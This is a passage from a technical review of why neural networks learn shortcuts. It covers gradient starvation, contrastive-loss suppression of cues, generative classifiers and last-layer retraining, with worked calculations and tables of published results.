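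One objection is that "easier" might just mean "whatever the network ends up learning". Counting straight pieces or pixels avoids this, because both counts are fixed before training. So does measuring how accurately a linear rule can read each cue off the untrained network. In earlier work, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images with two equally predictive cues, and the cue that scored higher on this measure usually came to dominate the representation. Measures based on how fast a network learns a cue are less dependable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that, in experiments on Waterbirds, such a measure missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

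### How one cue starves another

Learning the easy cue first can do lasting harm, because the network may never learn the hard one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Gradient Starvation*. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the network outputs a single number. The margin m of an example is its label multiplied by the output, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the strength with which an example pulls on the network's weights is

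$$1-\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where σ is the function that turns an output into a probability. At the start of training the margins are near zero, so every example has a pull of 0.5, and this acts on the weights for both cues. The weights for the easier cue respond faster, and the margins of the examples that it classifies correctly rise. At a margin of 3 the pull of each such example has fallen to about 0.047. It is now weak for every cue, including the harder one, even though the harder cue carries as much information about the label as before.

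The size of this effect depends on whether the shortcut has exceptions. The table follows 100 examples. The shortcut gets 95 right and 5 wrong, so a margin of 3 on the 95 means a margin of −3 on the 5. All 100 examples pull the network towards the intended cue. The last column gives their total pull if the shortcut had been right on all 100.

| Margin due to the shortcut | Pull of the 95 | Pull of the 5 exceptions | Total pull towards the intended cue | Total with no exceptions |
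|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 29.2 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |

With exceptions in the training data, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of about 2.94, where the pull of the 5 exceptions cancels the pull of the other 95 examples. The intended cue keeps almost a fifth of its original pull, so the network can still learn it slowly. Without exceptions, the margin keeps rising, and by a margin of 5 the total pull has fallen to 0.7. Starvation should therefore be worst when the shortcut is perfect in the training data, as in the stars and moons example.

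Pezeshki and colleagues proved a formal version of this view for a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its weights. They call a feature stronger when the same change in the weights moves the outputs further, and they assume that two features of unequal strength occur partly in the same examples. Under these conditions, making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The result therefore covers what the network has learned by the end of training as well as how fast it learns. However, the features in the proof are mathematical directions and need not match anything a person would name.

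They also give a visual example in which two classes of points form interlocking curves and the best boundary between them bends. Shifting the points slightly makes it just possible to separate the classes with a straight line. After this shift, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, several standard penalties and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

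What did bring it back was a change to the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat{y}_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^{2}$$

ŷ is the output for an example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the loss is lowest when every example has the same moderate margin. A single cue usually leaves some examples above that margin and others below it, so the network can reduce the loss by also using the second cue. The penalty's success supports the starvation account, because the data and the network's design stayed the same.

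### The XOR theorem

The proof by Pezeshki and colleagues treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, which rules out the kind of learning that makes deep networks useful. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes that restriction for one problem. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small batch of examples, and in the paper's setting every batch is new.

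Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority) and is its opposite in the remaining fraction λ (the minority). The other numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and training adjusts both layers of weights.

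Training then goes through the following phases:

- In a very short opening phase, the weight that each neuron gives to the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but the push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 when the inputs have 10,000 numbers. By the end of this phase the network predicts from the shortcut alone.
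- For the rest of training, the large margins on the majority slow the growth of the shortcut weights and suppress the growth of the XOR weights exponentially. This is starvation again.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, so the failure can't be due to XOR being too hard or to a shortage of data.

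The theorem requires the minority's share, λ, to shrink to zero faster than 1/log d. The proof uses this assumption only in the last phase, to keep the minority from pushing the shortcut weights back down. For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation, not a full proof. In simulations with a large enough minority, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although a separate set of neurons retained the shortcut.

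Their simplified calculation estimates when XOR overtakes the shortcut in a single neuron. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of training time for a minority of 10 percent, 59 for 1 percent and 404 for 0.1 percent. These figures indicate how much sooner XOR can overtake the shortcut with a few more minority examples, but the times are probably too short for a real network. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a minority of 10 percent, XOR stayed heavily suppressed throughout the run shown.

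This seems to conflict with the banded data of Shah and colleagues, where 5 percent of exceptions did not lead the networks to use the better cue. A likely reason is that their networks saw the same examples repeatedly. The networks classified 98 to almost 100 percent of the training examples correctly, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Once an exception is memorised, it has a large margin and almost no effect on further training. A network that sees new examples in every batch cannot memorise the exceptions in this way. Sagawa and colleagues' networks also fitted their rare training examples almost perfectly, so training on repeated examples may be closer to ordinary practice.

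The theorem also affects how to interpret the success of reweighting. Drawing equally from all groups raises the effective λ, which slows the shortcut's early growth and leaves a stronger training signal for the intended cue. Both views therefore predict that rebalancing will improve worst-group accuracy, so the improvement can't help decide between them.

### Broad distinctions before narrow ones

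A related theory explains why networks learn fine distinctions between similar things late. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. Although the trained network computes a linear function of its input, its weights change nonlinearly during training.

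Consider a network that has to learn the properties of four living things:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns and gives each a strength s. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of √7, or 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or 1.73. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. The broader contrast is stronger because it involves more items and more of their properties.

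In a network with two layers of weights that start out small, the amount a that the network has learned of each pattern follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

Learning is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. The factor a appears because the pattern passes through both layers, and how fast each layer learns depends on how strongly the other transmits the signal. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s. If a starts at 0.001, the network has learned half of the animal–plant contrast at time 2.2 and half of the canary–salmon contrast at time 3.5.

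When the network has learned 90 percent of the animal–plant contrast, it has learned only 21 percent of the canary–salmon contrast. At that point, its output for "flies", which should be 1 for the canary and 0 for everything else, is 0.58 for the canary, 0.37 for the salmon and 0.03 for the oak. The salmon's output is too high because the salmon resembles the canary in other ways. This resemblance-matching is temporary, and the outputs approach the correct values with further training.

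A network with a single layer of weights would learn the same fraction of every contrast at the same time, so the delay comes from depth. However, the data determine the strength s of each contrast. A fine contrast that few examples depend on has a small s, so this explanation partly overlaps with the data view.

This view also explains why a network learns small differences late, but not why it might never learn them. A deep linear network that minimises squared error learns each pattern without interference from the others, and eventually learns them all. If a fully trained network still confuses similar things, that needs another explanation, such as starvation or a lack of examples in which the small difference matters.

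### When a complex cue is worth its cost

Whether a network eventually gives up a shortcut may depend on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to writing a message that describes the labels as briefly as possible. The message first describes a rule and then corrects the rule's errors. For a rule p and N examples, its expected length in bits is

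$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\right]$$

L(p), the length of the rule's description, is counted only once, while the other term grows with every example. With little data, the shortest message uses a simple rule that makes some mistakes. With enough data, a more complex rule that makes fewer mistakes gives a shorter one.

For example, suppose a shortcut is right 95 percent of the time, and a complex cue is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes 0.286 bits per example, so the complex cue gives the shorter total description above about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 percent of the time, correcting its errors takes only 0.081 bits per example, and the threshold rises to about 12,400 examples.

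To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the label, but less reliably than its shape. The results fit the formula. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and networks trained on many relied on shape. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the switch to shape came earlier.

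In another version, each image had a small watermark, and the networks could predict the label more accurately by memorising many watermark patterns. These patterns depended on the supposed conditions of the image's origin, so they would not help under new conditions. Reliance on shape was highest with a moderate amount of data. More data did harm, because the networks learned the watermarks and relied less on shape. Until then, simplicity bias had protected them from this complex shortcut. A larger set of patterns delayed the shift from shape to watermarks.

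Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The prediction is not fully independent of the result, though. Marty and colleagues measured how hard each rule was to learn by training the same kind of network on one cue alone and adding up the extra loss before it had learned that cue. They therefore used learning speed with one cue to predict behaviour with several. This is still informative, but it does not explain why networks learn one cue faster than another. The theory also assumes that each rule uses a single cue, whereas the networks switched gradually and used a mixture of cues in between.

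The compression account suggests another explanation for the banded data. A training set just large enough to teach a network the bands alone may be too small when a 95 percent shortcut is also present, because the bands then save only 0.286 bits per example instead of one bit. If so, more data would have solved the problem. On the starvation account, more data would help only if the network did not also memorise the new exceptions. Repeating the experiment with much larger training sets would help separate these explanations.

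### Simplicity as the reason networks work

Critics of this view point out that the same bias may be what allows networks to generalise at all. For example, seven yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination. If a network has seen the right answers for 100 combinations, about 268 million rules still fit, and for each unseen combination exactly half of them give the wrong answer. A learner that chose among these rules at random would be guessing on the unseen combinations, so it has to favour some rules over others to do better.

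According to the research that *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews, the usual network designs and training methods give simple rules a large share of the probability and complex rules an exponentially smaller one. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a claim by Mingard and colleagues that neural networks have a built-in Occam's razor. Pezeshki and colleagues concede that starving the weaker cues can prevent overfitting if the dominant cue is the same in training and in use.

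This reply shows that simplicity bias is useful when the intended rule is simple, but the bias does harm when a shortcut is simpler. The networks trained on banded data lost 5 points of accuracy on new data of exactly the same kind, so the harm does not require a change in conditions. *Sometimes less is more* also describes recent work on transformers, the network design behind most language models. Their simplicity bias is so strong that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn the rule.

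In practice, the reply does mean that removing the bias altogether would be a mistake. Shah and colleagues tried two common ways of making networks more robust, combining several networks and training networks on inputs altered to mislead them, but neither made the networks use the complex cues. A method that made networks use complex cues indiscriminately might also make them use complex shortcuts, like the watermarks in the digit images.

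"Simple" also has several meanings in this debate. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists some and points out that they are not equivalent. For example, a rule may be called simple because it varies slowly across the inputs, or because its output changes little when the input does. Evidence that networks generalise because of one kind of simplicity therefore does not show that another kind causes shortcuts.

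### Architecture or training

Researchers also disagree about where simplicity bias comes from, and its source affects what might change it. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise work on both sides. Kalimeris and colleagues found that a network trained with SGD mostly learns a linear classifier at first and more complex rules later, which suggests that the bias comes from training. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights already compute simple functions, and they attribute the bias to the network's design, including activation functions such as ReLU. Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradients and reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD.

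The last result suggests that generalisation does not depend on gradient descent, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because networks can reach the same accuracy using different cues. Testing the view discussed here would require training networks without gradients on data with an easy and a hard cue, then randomising each cue in turn.

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) provides clearer evidence that design matters. The task was to separate two circles of points, one inside the other, on a plane in a high-dimensional space. Plain networks with a single hidden layer could learn this however the plane was oriented. ResNet-18, a much larger image network, seldom could when the plane was chosen at random. It succeeded when both axes of the plane lay in directions its design made it sensitive to. Otherwise it fitted noise in other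 directions. A cue that is easy for one design can therefore be nearly impossible for another to learn, just as a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

A network's design can explain only part of its shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues changed the depth and activation function while keeping the data the same, and the bias changed. Pezeshki and colleagues kept the data and network the same but changed the loss, and the network began to use a cue it had ignored. Design seems to have a large influence on which cues are easy. Whether an easy cue then keeps the network from learning a harder one depends on how each example's influence on the weights changes during training, and therefore on the loss.

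## The view that the training objective does not ask for the finer cue

According to the third view, a network can reach the lowest possible loss without using the finer cue. This differs from the claim about learning order. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on banded data could have lowered their loss on new examples by learning the bands, so a better learning procedure might have found the bands. If the loss is already at its minimum without the finer cue, a better procedure cannot lower it further.

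The stars and moons fit this description, because a rule based on position and a rule based on shape had the same cross-entropy. Most research on this view, though, concerns contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching inputs together and pushes those of non-matching inputs apart. CLIP learned to match images with captions this way. The network only has to pick the match out of a set of alternatives, so what it needs to encode depends on the alternatives.

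### What a batch of comparisons rewards

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE. For a single input, known as the anchor, it is

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{s_i^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here s<sup>+</sup> is the similarity between the anchor's representation and that of its match, and s<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> is its similarity to the i-th of m non-matching inputs, the negatives. All representations have length 1, so similarity runs from −1 to 1. A lower temperature τ magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the match among all m + 1 candidates, so InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for identifying the match. For photographs, the anchor and its match are usually two versions of one image with different cropping or colours.

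Suppose the match has a similarity of 1, each of 255 unrelated negatives has a similarity of 0, and the temperature is 0.1. The match contributes e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,026, to the denominator, and the negatives together contribute 255, so the loss is about 0.01. If one of the negatives is instead an image that the network cannot distinguish from the match, its similarity is also 1. The network then splits its probability between the two, and the loss rises to about 0.70.

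A finer cue reduces the loss substantially only in the second batch. Even there, the network doesn't have to separate the two images completely. The loss falls to 0.32 when the lookalike's similarity is 0.9, and to 0.02 when it is 0.5.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, derive that the gradient on a negative's representation, and so the negative's effect on training, is proportional to its share of the denominator. All 255 negatives in the first batch together have a share of about 1 percent, while the lookalike in the second batch has almost 50 percent by itself.

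Random batches seldom contain such a lookalike. If a collection has a million images and each has exactly one lookalike, an image's lookalike will appear among 255 random negatives about once in 3,900 batches. Learning to separate every such pair would lower the average loss by only about 0.0002. This view overlaps with the data view. Here, though, training rarely compares an image with its lookalike, although the images contain the information the network needs to learn the difference.

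In an experiment in *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), researchers added a unique watermark to the top left corner of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They trained a network on these images with SimCLR, a common contrastive method. The loss quickly dropped to zero once the network had learned the watermarks, and it fell much more slowly when the images had none.

### Different encoders with the same loss

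Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can minimize its training loss and still suppress a cue. By their definition, an encoder suppresses a cue if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the cue takes. It distinguishes the cue if different values always produce separate sets of representations. Their first proposition states that, for any cue, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both reach the minimum InfoNCE loss.

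The proof is for the limit of infinitely many negatives, where the loss splits into two parts. The first is lowest when both versions of an image have the same representation, and the second is lowest when the representations of different images are spread evenly over the sphere they lie on. The proof assumes that the cues vary independently and that each has values spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension. Under these assumptions, an encoder that copies only the colour minimises both parts, and so does one that copies only the shape.

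Under this assumption, every cue is rich enough to fill the whole representation by itself, but real cues may not be. For example, a network that encoded only ten colours would confuse the match with every negative of the same colour. The proposition therefore shows that suppression can persist even after perfect training, but not which natural cues are rich enough to cause it.

In related work on text, *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) constructs "pseudo-optimal" text encoders for CLIP-style models. These encoders align captions with images as well as the true optimum does, but they do not separate "flowers" from "no flowers", which is the difference a minimal pair would test.

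### Colour, shape and texture

Robinson and colleagues looked for such conflicts in trained networks. They used Trifeature, a set of 100,000 artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take one of ten values. They trained 33 encoders with SimCLR under different settings, without the usual colour changes, so that both versions of an image kept its colour. Then they trained a linear readout on each encoder to predict each cue.

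Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss predicted colour better but shape and texture worse. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the photographed objects worse.

These correlations may arise partly because encoders trained at high temperatures did best on the kind of loss they had trained on. The encoders had trained at different temperatures, but Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at 0.5, a high temperature, to make the losses comparable. The encoders trained at high temperatures were also the ones that favoured colour.

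The effect of the training settings is better evidence. Robinson and colleagues made the comparisons harder by lowering the temperature and by sampling more negatives that resembled the anchor. Both changes made shape and texture easier to read out from the encoders, and colour harder. The images were the same throughout, so the data alone can't explain which cue the encoders kept.

A calculation suggests why temperature matters so much. Suppose an encoder represents only colour, so that two images have a similarity of 1 if they share a colour and 0 otherwise. About 25 of 255 random negatives will share the anchor's colour. The table compares this encoder with one that gives every image the same representation and one that separates every negative from the match.

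| Temperature | Loss with no cue | Loss with colour only | Loss with every negative at similarity 0 | Share of the reduction that colour achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.55 | 4.05 | 3.57 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 0.01 | 41% |

At the higher temperature, colour alone achieves most of the possible reduction in the loss, but at the lower temperature, most of the reduction depends on separating images of the same colour.

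This doesn't explain why the encoder discards colour, but Robinson and colleagues' second proposition does. If the anchor, its match and all the negatives share the same value of a cue, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that cue. Suppose each comparison uses images of a single colour, but the colour varies between comparisons. Colour then can't help to identify the match. Minimising the loss also requires the representations of each colour's images to spread evenly over the whole sphere. Red images and blue images therefore have the same distribution of representations, so the encoder has discarded colour.

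Hard negatives bring training closer to this condition because they resemble the anchor in the cues that the encoder already uses. Training on them favors learning other cues, but it also makes the old ones less useful. A later section discusses how well this training teaches fine discrimination in practice.

### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It moves the match's representation away from the anchor's and the negatives' representations towards it, by a small amount ε. These moves weaken whatever cues the encoder currently uses to identify the match. Because the worst possible moves have a simple form, the method only has to change the similarities in the loss:

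$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\ln\frac{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{(s_i^{-}+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training then minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In the earlier batch of unrelated negatives, with ε at 0.1, the modified loss is 0.08 instead of 0.01, so the encoder can still reduce it noticeably by using additional cues. The change multiplies every negative's term by the same factor, so unlike a lower temperature, it does not shift weight towards the negatives that resemble the anchor. This may be why the encoder doesn't lose the cues it already has.

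On Trifeature, the method improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gain on ordinary photographs was small: accuracy on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, rose from 80.4 to 81.1 percent at the best setting. On chest scans from a study of chronic lung disease, a linear readout explained 61.5 percent of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6 percent. The gain on photographs may be small because the method recovers only some of the suppressed cues, or because photographs have fewer useful cues to recover than Trifeature's artificial images do.

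Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts. It also does not directly show which cues it has weakened.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that a few bits of an easily learned shared cue can prevent a contrastive network from learning competing cues. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues adapted that design to images with captions. They gave each image its own number, pasted it over the image as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each of the image's five captions. The number had nothing to do with the scene, but a network could use it to match every image with its captions.

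They trained two models on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. CLIP had already learned from a very large number of image-caption pairs, while VSE++, a smaller model, started from scratch. They tested the models on finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score adds the percentages of searches in which a right answer came first, in the top five and in the top ten, in both directions, so the maximum is 600.

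Both models scored perfectly when the numbers were in both the training and test data. When Bleeker and colleagues removed the numbers from the test data, VSE++'s score fell almost to zero. CLIP scored lower than it had before any training on these collections, so it had lost some of its earlier ability to match images with captions.

The added numbers harmed training almost entirely because they served as a shortcut, not because they cluttered the images or captions. Bleeker and colleagues tested this by putting numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they could not help match the two. CLIP's score did not fall, and VSE++'s fell only a little, mainly when the numbers were on the MS-COCO captions. The damage from the shortcut also grew as the numbers distinguished more of the pairs in a batch.

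They then tried two remedies, implicit feature modification and latent target decoding. Latent target decoding also trains the model to reconstruct a separate language model's representation of a caption from its own representation of that caption. In principle, this stops the caption encoder from keeping only the number. All scores below are from tests without numbers.

| Model and collection | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and latent target decoding | With numbers and implicit feature modification |
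|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The first two columns of scores come from the runs that tested latent target decoding; the corresponding runs for the other remedy gave similar scores. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++, possibly because CLIP already encoded other cues, whereas VSE++ had to learn them from the start. Latent target decoding helped both models, which supports the view that changing the objective can preserve cues that InfoNCE leaves out. But on MS-COCO, neither remedy brought scores close to those without numbers.

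Natural image-caption pairs probably don't contain a shortcut as convenient as a unique number. The experiment shows how much a network can discard while still matching the training pairs, but not how much CLIP discards in ordinary training.

Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive learning loses detail when an image has several captions. One caption might mention "a couple of boats and a red car" and another a couple of boats and a car on a street. They prove that the image's representation will never contain everything in both captions, assuming that contrastive training keeps only what an image shares with the caption it is being compared with. They concede that the loss has no explicit term for discarding the rest, so the experiment with planted numbers is stronger evidence than the theorem.

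### When subclasses merge

InfoNCE allows an encoder to discard a cue, while other objectives push it to do so. In supervised contrastive learning, any two images with the same label count as a match. If the labels are "dog" and "cat", training pulls the representations of fluffy and smooth-haired dogs together. The loss is lowest when all the training images of dogs have exactly the same representation. Researchers call it class collapse when the subclasses also merge on new images.

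*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a minimal loss does not guarantee class collapse on new images. The proof uses a linear network whose inputs have many more dimensions than there are training images. Such a network can respond to fluffiness and still give all the training dogs the same representation, by using the random noise in each image to cancel the difference between fluffy dogs and the rest. New images have different noise, so the difference reappears. But of all the networks with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores fluffiness.

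They find the same division in unsupervised contrastive learning, where each image is matched with an altered version of itself. If the representation has too few dimensions for all the cues, some networks with the lowest loss keep the cue that determines the class. Of all the networks with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps the cues that vary most between images, and it drops the class cue if that cue is not among them.

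These results show that the objective explains only part of the failure. Several solutions satisfy it, so something else must determine which one the network learns. Xue and colleagues conjecture that it is the simplicity bias of gradient descent. If so, this view and the one about learning order describe two parts of the same process.

They also found that networks can learn a fine distinction and then lose it. They trained an image network on CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 categories into 20 broad classes, using only the broad labels. At intervals, they tested how well a linear readout could recover all 100 categories. Accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the broad classes never fell. Accuracy on some of the narrow categories reached about 80 percent before the decline.

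Gradient starvation can't easily explain this decline, since it describes why a network fails to learn a cue in the first place. The training objective explains it better, because the remaining differences within each class kept the loss above its minimum.

Changing the objective reduced the problem. When Xue and colleagues combined the supervised loss with the unsupervised one, which trains the network to keep each image distinct from the others, accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 26.1 to 41.4 percent.

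Larger representations helped too. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues added two random bits to each CIFAR-10 image as an irrelevant cue that both versions of the image shared. Widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the narrower categories from 34.4 to 76.7 percent, though some of the gain may come from other benefits of a wider network rather than relief from suppression. But Xue and colleagues also prove that when the irrelevant cues are numerous enough and the alterations disturb the class cue but not the irrelevant ones, the solution with the smallest weights drops the class cue however large the representation is.

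### Classifiers that model the whole input

If networks learn shortcuts because part of the input is enough to satisfy the objective, an objective that covers the whole input should reduce shortcut learning. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and then chooses the label for which p(x | y)p(y) is highest. To assign high probability to the images of stars and moons, it has to learn what the objects look like as well as where they are.

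*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested this idea on five datasets. For images, it used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to an image. To classify an image, the model predicts the added noise under each possible label and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. For text, the paper used a language model that predicts the words one at a time, given the label. This model chooses the label that makes the whole text most probable.

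The table compares standard discriminative training with the generative method. "Usual" means accuracy on data like the training data. "Shifted" means accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, at a new hospital for Camelyon, and in the worst region at a later time for FMoW.

| Dataset | Discriminative: usual | Discriminative: shifted | Generative: usual | Generative: shifted |
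|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on backgrounds) | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better under every shift, without any information about the unintended cues. But the size of their advantage depends on the comparison. On CelebA, a discriminative network trained on equal numbers from each class scored 68.9 percent in the worst group, only half a point less than the generative classifier. On Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every network from scratch, and their standard network did much worse than those in the earlier comparisons, which scored at least 60 percent in the worst group. Group DRO has scored more than 90 percent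 in that group, though it relies on group labels.

The image classifiers differed in design as well as training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Size probably doesn't explain the difference in results, though, because larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds.

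Li, Kumar and Pathak measured how strongly individual comments affected training on text. In the discriminative network, the gradient from comments that fitted the shortcut soon fell almost to zero, as the starvation account predicts. In the generative network it did not fade, because the model could always make the words of a comment a little more probable.

Modelling the whole input does not make a classifier ignore shortcuts. Bayes' rule gives

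$$-\ln p(x\mid y)=-\ln p(x)-\ln p(y\mid x)+\ln p(y)$$

The term −ln p(y | x) is the ordinary cross-entropy. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, both kinds of training therefore lead to the same p(y | x) on inputs like the training data. If the intended cue is unreliable and the shortcut adds information, as with the ink marks around skin lesions, a perfect generative classifier will use the shortcut too. When the cues are tied, the classifier has to learn both, but the objective does not determine which one it should follow when they conflict.

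Li, Kumar and Pathak found results consistent with this when they compared two simple linear classifiers, one generative and one discriminative, on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90 percent of the time. When the intended cue was almost perfectly reliable, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative one relied on the shortcut until it had trained on thousands. When they added noise that reduced the intended cue's reliability to about 95 percent, the generative classifier did worse on both usual and shifted data.

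A diffusion classifier has to process each image many times for every possible label, which Li, Kumar and Pathak say currently takes an impractical amount of computation. The method also lowered usual accuracy on CivilComments by almost 11 points. None of the five datasets consists of minimal pairs, so the results are better evidence about shortcuts than about fine discrimination. A decisive detail may occupy only a few pixels or one word and so contribute little to the loss for the whole input.

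The best evidence that the objective itself matters comes from a comparison on CivilComments in which the networks had the same design and size:

| What the network learned to predict | Usual accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The text, and then the label from the text | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The text from the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The second network, like the third, had to predict all the words of each comment, so it presumably encoded much more than the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was still no better than the first network's.

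## The view that the finer cue is encoded but not used

According to the fourth view, a network's representation often contains the intended cue, but the readout gives it too little weight. That could explain why, on CivilComments, learning to predict every word of a comment did not improve worst-group accuracy. If the view is right, researchers could also remove many shortcuts by changing the readout, without retraining the encoder.

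### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on ordinary classifiers. The readout of such a network is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased data.
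2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples in which every group is equally common.

The earlier example, in which shape is right 90 percent of the time and background 95 percent, shows how this can work. If the encoder outputs one number for each cue, a last layer fitted on the biased data gives the background the larger weight and follows it whenever the two disagree. Refitting that layer on balanced data, where the background is right only half the time, changes the background's weight to ln(0.5/0.5), or zero. Accuracy is then 90 percent in every group, although the encoder's output has not changed.

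The table shows accuracy in percent before and after Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer.

| Dataset | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

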